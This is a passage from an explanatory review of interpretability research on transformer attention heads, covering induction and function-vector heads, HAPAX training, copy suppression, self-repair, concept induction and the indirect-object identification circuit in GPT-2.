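They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused large losses. The gap between the two groups grew with model size, and in the smallest model they mattered about equally. Removing induction heads probably did little harm in the larger models because the heads carrying information about the task were still in place. Literal copying also doesn't help with many of these tasks. For example, no head can copy "Cairo" from the prompt about Greece and China, because the word isn't in it.

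The ranking reversed on the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap became less clear as models grew. In the smallest models, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads. The reversal makes sense because the measure uses ordinary documents. These seldom contain lists of worked examples of a task, but they do repeat names and phrases, so copying often gives the right token.

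This may also explain an apparently contrary result from Crosbie and Shutova (2024). In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, they found that large open models did worse at few-shot tasks without their induction heads. Blocking only the attention pattern of these heads hurt performance at least as much as removing the heads entirely. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such effects to heads that do both jobs. The blocking experiment shows that the attention pattern matters, but a head could use the same pattern to fetch information about the task instead of a token to copy.

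Even so, induction might have mattered earlier in training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many of the later function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Function-vector heads with low induction scores were also important, which is hard to explain under another view they considered, that function-vector heads combine induction with something else.

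Removing heads from a finished model can't settle whether induction was a necessary stage. For that, someone has to interfere with training.

### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a training regime called HAPAX, named after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 41.7 billion tokens and left some tokens out of the loss, so the model still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them.

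The rule excludes a token if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair earlier in the text. In "the cat sat, the cat ran", with one token per word and the comma as its own token, the rule excludes the second "cat" because "the cat" has already appeared, but keeps "ran" because "cat ran" is new. The rule excluded 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7 per cent of the total. A stricter version also treated tokens with similar embeddings as matches, such as "National" with and without a space in front, and excluded 52.5 per cent.

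HAPAX penalizes copying as well as withholding the reward for it, a stronger effect than the word "masking" suggests. In the example, an induction head at the second "cat" would predict "sat", which is wrong. The same holds for every token that still counts toward the loss, because the pair it forms with the token before it is new by definition.

Accuracy in copying repeated random tokens was 66 per cent lower than in an ordinarily trained model, and 89 per cent lower under the stricter rule. The loss of training signal alone did not cause this drop. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens masked could repeat sequences with 93.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model.

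Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks that call for new answers, including translation and factual questions, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples and a model can succeed by repeating it. So they ran a second evaluation in which no example had the same answer as the question.

| Evaluation | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Tasks on which HAPAX did significantly better | Tasks on which it did significantly worse |
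|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| Right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 26 | 2 |

On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2 to 4.7 per cent when the examples no longer contained the answer, which shows how much repetition had helped it. The HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 9.4 to 18.1 per cent with the same change.

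The experiment shows that few-shot ability on these tasks survived a large loss of copying. With the answer kept out, the ability also appeared at about the same point in training as in the ordinary model, and function-vector heads still developed. The second row does not prove that HAPAX makes a model better at such tasks, because a model trained against repetition has an advantage whenever the right answer is certain not to be a repeat. The stricter version had mixed results. It was better than the ordinary model on 7 tasks and worse on 17 with standard prompts, and better on 16 and worse on 10 with the answer kept out.

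The HAPAX model did not show the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads rose suddenly to a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the HAPAX model only one head reached that level, and it took about 1,800 steps. The HAPAX model's token-loss difference did not jump either, and it got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues computed this difference only from texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too. The sudden rise in the original measure therefore mostly reflects copying.

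They also found a weakness in the prefix-matching score, which measures only where a head attends. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. The original definition also requires an induction head to raise that probability, so studies that use only this score can count heads that work against copying as induction heads.

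The remaining prefix matching may come partly from the starting weights. Models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining fragments into words. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer with such heads into an untrained copy of the model, the highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, so some heads have a slight tendency towards induction before training.

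Because HAPAX weakened induction without removing it, a few weak induction heads could still have helped in-context learning develop. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, and most of the results come from a single training run. Two further runs and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### When induction heads form

The timing of the phase change turns out to depend more on training settings than on model size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes (the number of texts per weight update) and context sizes (the number of tokens per text). They fitted a formula for N, the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

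N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

B is the batch size and C is the context size. With a context size of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for a batch of 16 and 407 million for a batch of 512. The larger batch needs more tokens but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding model size did not improve the prediction.

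This helps explain why Olsson and colleagues' models changed at similar points in training despite their very different sizes, since they shared most of these settings. But the formula puts the change too early. Those models read about a million tokens per update in texts of 8,192 tokens, so the formula predicts a change after roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but it was observed after 1 to 5 billion. This may be partly because Aoyama and colleagues trained on texts of at most 2,048 tokens. Other settings, such as how slowly the learning rate rises at the start, may also matter.

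The training text must also contain enough repetition. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where pairs of tokens seldom recur. They also did not form when Aoyama and colleagues selected text so that only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair. Both how often pairs recur and how reliably a given token is followed by the same next token affect whether induction heads form.

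Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced this effect to particular training passages by estimating how much each one strengthened the induction heads of models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential passages were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of near-gibberish. When these passages, at most 10 per cent of the total, were left out, the heads formed later, and when they were repeated, the heads formed sooner. Removing or repeating as many random passages had little effect. All the models ended up with heads of similar strength.

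The token-loss difference changed along with the induction heads, which Chen and colleagues regard as direct causal evidence that these heads drive in-context learning. Given the HAPAX results on this measure, the finding is evidence for a link between induction heads and copying. Chen and colleagues did not report few-shot accuracy for these interventions, and they acknowledge that a hidden common cause remains possible. Repetitive passages could be such a cause, since they could also train other parts of a model to exploit repetition.

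Many heads that act as induction heads early in training later stop doing so. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Two thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit already passed the test after 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. But only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final set were in both, because many early heads lost the behaviour and others acquired it late. Some former induction heads came to attend to the first token of every text, and removing them no longer affected copying. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token and still contributed to copying, although their attention no longer qualified them as induction heads. This is a preprint by a single author, but if its results hold up, a list of induction heads is valid only for the point in training at which it was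 made.

### Whether their presence shows that they matter

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to increase in-context learning by training models to do more induction. They mixed snippets into ordinary training text, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. They put a snippet before about half of the texts at the start of training and reduced this share to zero by the end. Other models got snippets with the second half in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

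In models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters, the snippets made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers. Few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had the earliest peak in induction scores and did best on a separate set of few-shot tasks. (Training on reversed snippets produced almost no heads that copy backwards at any size.)

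Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. At 1 billion parameters, the score on the separate set of tasks fell by 19.5 per cent in the naturally trained model and by 14.5 per cent in the model trained with forward snippets. Removing the same number of random heads lowered the scores by 4.0 and 2.6 per cent. At 0.13 billion parameters, the falls were 22.6 and 4.9 per cent, and removing random heads raised the scores. The extra heads produced by the snippets seem to have been largely redundant. Sabry and Belz distinguish between a mechanism that exists and one that is "load-bearing", meaning that the model's performance depends on it.

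Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, so some of the loss may come from heads that are both types. The greater effect of ablating induction heads than random heads is therefore not clear evidence against Yin and Steinhardt.

*Reading Without a Reader* also found no statistically significant relation between a model's top induction score and its gain from context, though the correlation across its eight models was positive (ρ = 0.57, p = 0.14). In one model, removing the best induction head reduced performance on an artificial copying task by 1.41, while removing the MLP layer next to it reduced performance by 2.16, so even copying depends on more than the attention head.

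### What remains of the original claim

The claim that induction heads account for most of in-context learning holds up best for small models without MLP layers, with in-context learning measured by the token-loss difference. This is also where Olsson and colleagues had the strongest evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly links the causal evidence from ablations to attention-only models and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

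In large models, induction heads are common and affect how well a model predicts repeated text. No one has shown that they account for most of the token-loss difference in these models, and Yin and Steinhardt's experiments suggest that their lead over function-vector heads shrinks as models get larger. For few-shot learning above 1 billion parameters, the evidence is against the original claim, at least for heads that do little besides induction. It is still unclear whether induction helps the other heads develop. HAPAX shows that they don't need a sudden burst of strong induction heads, but they may need a few weak ones.

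The balance also depends on how a model acquires its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary 36-layer model, one that started shallow and grew by copying blocks of its own layers, and one that ran the same block of layers twice. Removing the top induction heads hurt few-shot performance and the prediction of late tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, most strong induction heads descended from heads that already showed induction behaviour early in training. Function-vector heads also remained important. So the share of in-context learning that induction heads explain may vary even among models of the same size trained on the same text.

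## Copying tokens, copying meanings and suppressing copies

An induction head raises the probability of the token it attends to. Some heads lower it instead, as several in the HAPAX model did. Other heads copy a whole word at once, or copy whichever token fills a certain place in a pattern. All of these heads use earlier text to change the prediction, but they differ in what they match and what they write.

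### Suppressing a copy

The best-understood case of suppression is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 7, both counted from zero). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied it on ordinary web text in *Copy Suppression* (2023). Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love", which has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

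In the QK step, the query of head 10.7 carries the token that the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head's query carries the current token. By layer 10 the residual stream contains a guess at the next token, and one can read it by applying the unembedding matrix early, a technique called the logit lens. McDougall and colleagues built a table with each token's unembedding vector as the query and each token's embedding, after the first MLP layer, as the key. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, the best match for a predicted token was the same token in the context. The match was much weaker when they used embeddings for both the query and the key, so the head does not simply attend to copies of the current token.

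The OV step lowers the logit of whatever token the head attends to. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten whose logits fell most. On real text, this happened in 78.24 per cent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

To see how much of the head's effect these two steps explain, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

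share explained = 1 − (D_kept / D_removed)

D_kept is the average divergence when the head only suppresses copies, and D_removed is the divergence when its mean output replaces its direct effect. The result was 76.9 per cent. The figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. It also takes the head's attention weights as given, and McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when suppression happens or how strong it will be.

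It is also unclear why copy-suppressing heads form. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, so the head may exist to restrain confident copying, but this could also be a side effect. GPT-2 medium has similar heads, and the Pythia models have weaker examples.

### Self-repair, and whether anything is repaired

If an experimenter removes the heads that copied a token, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it lowers that token's logit by less and partly offsets the removal. Researchers call such compensation by later parts of a model self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it would have been an obvious reason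 for backups to form.

McDougall and colleagues measured the role of copy suppression in the name-completion task of Wang and colleagues. They removed the three main heads that copy the right name and recorded how much each later head's contribution changed. Two negative name-mover heads, including head 10.7, accounted for 39 per cent of the later heads' compensation for the loss. These two heads normally lower the right name's logit. Backup heads supplied much of the rest. They attend less to a name when earlier heads have copied it, and more when those heads are gone. Most backup heads changed little when the researchers removed the right name's unembedding direction from their input, so they must depend on some other signal.

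Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated, and ΔDE is the change in what the head directly adds to that logit. Self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

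Self-repair occurred in every model family but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without it. The final normalization restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda consider this figure only a rough guide. Normalization divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so everything that remains is divided by a smaller number and has a larger effect. A few MLP neurons also contributed, because they normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less when it is gone. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They also remarked, on anecdotal evidence, that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, ablation measures the importance of induction heads more accurately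 than that of most other heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single mechanism after all, and that it is at work before anyone ablates anything. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength λ. At λ = 1 the signal is intact, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it has the value from a matched prompt with the opposite answer. A part that switched on only when the signal failed would contribute a constant amount down to some level of λ and then more. They found a straight line instead:

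E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the later part's contribution to the right answer, "own" is its contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the part always works against the signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. When the signal weakens, the part opposes it less, which looks like repair.

They mainly tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small by altering two of the name-copying heads. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit responded linearly to the signal, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, so neutralizing the signal raises its contribution by 0.886 even though the head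 itself is unchanged.

This agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found about head 10.7. The result differs more from earlier work on the backup heads, which that work described as taking over when others fail. Five of them also had a reliable slope, but the steepest was only −0.127. The straight line holds only between λ = −1 and 1, and for one of the two altered heads, replacing its output with the mean falls outside that range on 40 per cent of prompt pairs. Ordinary ablations may therefore cause effects that the line doesn't describe.

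Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to normalization. This doesn't refute the 30 per cent estimate, because they replaced one signal with another, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a signal does. There is good evidence that some apparent repair comes from parts of the model that always oppose each other, but two tasks are too few to show that all of it does.

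### Copying a word's meaning

Copying one token at a time can't explain translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Olsson and colleagues had described one head that matched words across languages. Feucht, Todd and colleagues searched systematically for such heads in four open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025).

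Feucht and colleagues put a name of several tokens after a run of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the name's first token. With "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", the prompt would end in the second "w". They saved each head's output at the position just before that "w", patched it into a prompt without the earlier match, and measured how much more probable "ax" became. A head that makes a token more probable two steps ahead is probably carrying the whole word. They call heads that score high on this test concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured only the effect on the next token.

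The two rankings had little overlap, and the heads attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to repeat "windowpane" ("window", "p", "ane"), its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to the last token, "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token. Concept heads also did more than copy any run of tokens, since the largest effect on random tokens two steps ahead was at most a third of the largest effect on names.

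Feucht and colleagues then gave the models a numbered list of ten words and had them complete a parallel list, such as translations or synonyms. For each task, they used 1,024 prompts and replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with their averages. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results.

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Copying fails | Little effect |
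| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

Removing about 80 concept heads produced the largest difference in performance between translation and copying nonsense. The model could still copy English words after either ablation because either route is enough.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. It changed "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and reordered whole phrases. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

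In another experiment they took the outputs of the concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into one that translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads had changed the word but not the language. Function-vector heads, which encode the task, did the opposite: patching them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model answer in English but kept the word. (They didn't change the output language in the Spanish–Italian case.)

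In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function-vector head, and removing function-vector heads also ruins translation. Some of the ablation damage in the table may therefore come from losing information about the task rather than the word. Yin and Steinhardt found the same confound between function-vector heads and ordinary induction heads. The patching experiment helps because it shows that task information and word information are at least partly separate.

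The two routes are also less distinct in some models. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no firm explanation for Pythia, but it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others, so the routes may not have separated yet. Consistent with this, some concept heads in OLMo-2-7b had high token-copying scores early in training.

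### Copying by place in a pattern

A model can also copy a token because of its role in a pattern, even if that token has never followed the current one. In the prompt "cup dog cup, tree sun tree, book lamp", the next word should be "book", but "lamp" has not occurred before, so an ordinary induction head has nothing to match. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this task in Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained two complete examples and one incomplete one, all following either the pattern ABA or ABB, with randomly chosen tokens. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

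They propose three steps, each with its own kind of head:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third token of an example to the earlier token that equals it. They record where in the example that token stood, largely leaving out which token it was.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third token of each complete example and predict which place comes next, here "first".
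3. In late layers, retrieval heads attend to that place in the incomplete example and copy the token there.

The main causal test uses two prompts with the same right answer.

| Prompt | Pattern | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup dog cup, tree sun tree, book lamp | ABA | book |
| dog cup cup, sun tree tree, lamp book | ABB | book |

Suppose one copies a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the output carries the token "book", the answer stays the same. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer should become "lamp", which is wrong for both original prompts. Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far it moved the logits toward that answer. The high-scoring heads formed two groups, one in early layers at the ends of the examples and one in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the first two steps predict. To find retrieval heads, the researchers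 used prompts with the same pattern but swapped the two tokens in the incomplete example.

They also ablated heads in order of their scores. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. The patching and the ablations each used only 20 prompts, and both patterns are very simple, so the experiments show how one model does this task, not how it reasons in general.

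The scores of symbolic induction heads barely correlated with prefix matching (r = 0.13) but correlated strongly with function-vector scores on the same task (r = 0.82), so symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads seem to be largely the same heads. This suggests that function-vector heads, at least on this task, apply induction to places in a pattern instead of tokens.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task also develop symbol abstraction heads. Models trained with few rules and a small vocabulary first solved the task using simple token statistics and switched to the symbolic method only after further training.

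### Where the descriptions begin to need human concepts

The three-step mechanism needs no human concepts, although its name refers to abstract reasoning. Someone who knew only token numbers could see that 731, 12, 731 and 408, 55, 408 share a pattern, and that 90, 617 should continue with 90. They could also check copy suppression, which compares a predicted token with the tokens in the text. Both descriptions are incomplete. The outputs of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads keep some information about which tokens were present, and nearly a quarter of head 10.7's direct effect remains unexplained.

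Concept induction heads are harder to describe in this way. Given a list of token sequences that form words, one can find heads that attend to the end of a sequence and make its later tokens more probable. Feucht and colleagues took their list from a dataset of named subjects, so the choice of examples relied on human knowledge, but the measurement used only tokens and positions. Comparing token IDs can show that the output changed, but not that its meaning stayed the same. To check the claim that these heads carry meaning, one has to know that a Chinese word and a Spanish word both mean "child", or that a changed sentence is a paraphrase and not a mistake.

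## Choosing the right name: indirect-object identification

An ordinary induction head would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "the", because "the" followed the earlier "to". GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". To do this, it has to detect that "John" has occurred twice and then copy the other name. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads involved in this task. They include previous-token and induction heads, but here those heads supply the position of the first "John" instead of the word that followed it.

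Wang and colleagues call the repeated name the subject (S) and the other name the indirect object (IO). They label the positions in the sentence as follows:

- IO: "Mary"
- S1: the first "John"
- S1+1: "went", the token after S1
- S2: the second "John"
- END: the final "to", where the model predicts the next token

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, made by filling 15 sentence templates with random single-token names, places and objects. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. But the average probability of the indirect object was only 49 per cent, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names. The circuit explains why "Mary" scores above "John", but not why the model predicts a name at all.

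### Path patching

When an experimenter patches a head's output in the usual way, every later part of the model responds, so the result doesn't show which connection mattered. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver. It uses an altered prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", in which no name occurs twice. The experimenter

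1. runs the model on both prompts and saves the output of every head;
2. runs the original prompt again with the sender's output from the altered prompt and all other heads held at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLP layers;
3. saves the value that the receiver computes in this run;
4. runs the original prompt once more with that value in place and measures how much the gap between the two names changes.

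Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the logits as the receiver to find the heads that write the answer. They then used the queries of those heads as the receiver, and continued this way to the early layers. The table lists the heads they found, numbered by layer and head, in the order the model runs them.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
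| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 | S1 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | S1+1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | names |

### From the repeated name to the answer

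The previous-token heads at "went" record that the token just before it was "John". The induction heads at the second "John" (S2) match this record and attend to "went", while the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Both add information about the position of the first "John" to the residual stream at S2.

Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in the outputs of these heads from other prompts. When the first occurrence of the repeated name was in a different position, the gap between the names fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the position was the same but the name was different, the effect was less than 8 per cent as large. They did not work out how an induction head produces information about position, or confirm from the weights that the duplicate-token heads copy it.

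The S-inhibition heads carry this information from S2 to END, where it changes the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John". The information consists of a position signal, which steers the name movers away from S1's position, and a token signal, which steers them away from the name "John" wherever it appears.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names in the example keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first occurrence to where "Mary" was, so the token signal is still correct but the position signal is reversed. The table gives the resulting gap between the logits of IO and S.

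| | Position signal correct | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Token signal correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Token signal from an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Token signal reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative gap means that the model prefers "John". The six results roughly fit a simple sum:

gap ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each signal counts as 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and a token signal from an unrelated name counts as 0. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Patching from prompts with a longer opening barely changed the gap (3.57 against 3.56), so the position signal probably depends on the distance between S1 and S2 rather than the absolute position of S1.

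With "John" suppressed, the name movers put most of their attention on "Mary", 0.59 on average, and raise its logit. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix. The input name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The two negative name movers, one of which is the copy-suppressing head 10.7, lower the logits of the names they attend to. The backup name movers contribute little until an experimenter removes the three main name movers. They then compensate for most of the loss, so the logit gap falls by only 5 per cent. Four of the backup heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to the repeated name.

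Most of these steps involve only token identity and position. For example, heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to earlier copies of the current token in sequences of random tokens. But something must make the name movers attend to names and not to "store". Path patching can't identify it here, because the original and altered prompts have names in the same places.

### How well the 26 heads account for the task

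The gap produced by the 26-head circuit differs from the full model's by 0.46. A simpler 13-head circuit, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, differs by only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be better.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after the same heads are removed from both. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. The 13-head circuit did much worse, because it lacks heads that compensate for the removed ones in the full model. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the 26-head circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could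 not say what the circuit was missing.

They also tested minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least when certain other heads have been removed. Every head changed the gap by at least 1 per cent of its original size, though some only just passed. For example, with all the name movers and negative heads removed, adding backup head 9.0 raised the gap from 0.41 to 0.45.

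None of these tests removes the MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues removed all but the first, the gap became −1.1, so the attention heads can't do the task alone. The contribution of the MLP layers remains unexplained.

### The same heads in a task about colours

Identifying a circuit would be of little general use if the model built a new one for every task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the name circuit in a task that doesn't involve names. Each prompt gives one worked example, then lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

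GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium and began by repeating the name experiment there. They found all the main classes of heads again, with one notable difference. A negative mover head, 19.1, attended only to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowered its logit. This contributed more to the gap than any other head did. (Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, reports that the number of heads this task depends on also varies between model families.)

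In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour. Between these steps, three "content gatherer" heads replace the S-inhibition heads. They bring the question's object to the final position and direct the mover heads towards the right colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about what random choice among the three colours would give.

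Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one task, 25 (78 per cent) were important in both. Three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover mattered only for names, and the three content gatherers mattered only for colours. Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure such overlap, and the figure depends on their decision to count the top 2 per cent of heads at each stage. Overlap could also arise because some heads matter for almost everything, as Li and Subramani's ablations suggest. But Merullo and colleagues note that the published GPT-2 small circuit for comparing years shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

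The researchers then tried to repair the colour circuit, which gives stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap does. GPT-2 medium always chose one of the three listed colours, but it was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so ruled none out. The researchers forced the three S-inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend equally to the two wrong colours.

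| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| S-inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| Both | 93.7% |

Every answer that had been right stayed right. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right one, as expected from the name circuit.

The experiment shows that the mover heads respond to S-inhibition heads in the same way in both tasks. It doesn't show that the model could have found the answer on its own, because the researchers had to know the wrong colours to make this change. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the S-inhibition heads may come too early in the model, before it has worked out which object the question is about.

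### A solution with two heads

GPT-2 learned to choose names while learning to predict general text. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained tiny models only on a symbolic version of the task. Each input has a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker. The model must then output the name that appeared once. The task uses six names, and the models have no MLP layers or normalization.

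With one attention layer and one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads and the same number of parameters, it was always right. The output of the first head was close to the sum of the two names' directions, and that of the second was close to their difference:

(IO + S) + (IO − S) = 2 IO

The sum raises both names, while the difference raises the right one and cancels the wrong one. The match is approximate because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

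This is much shorter than GPT-2's method, which finds the repeat, redirects attention and then copies. Adhikari argues that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because they also have to serve other tasks. But the symbolic task is also much easier. Its third name is always the subject, whereas GPT-2's templates vary the positions of the names, so a model can add the first two names and subtract the third without checking for a repeat. Adhikari also trained on all 60 possible inputs, so perfect accuracy does not show that the method would work on new ones, and he did not test longer or more varied sequences.

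A two-layer model with one head per layer came closer to GPT-2's method. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input that the second layer's head used to compute its queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent for the queries, 93 per cent for the values and 27 per cent for the keys. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 also work by changing the queries of later heads.

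### Prompts that break the rule

Wang and colleagues summarize the circuit as a three-step rule: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the remaining name. The rule works on all 15 of their templates because each joins two names with "and" and then repeats one of them. If both names occur twice, the rule gives no answer.

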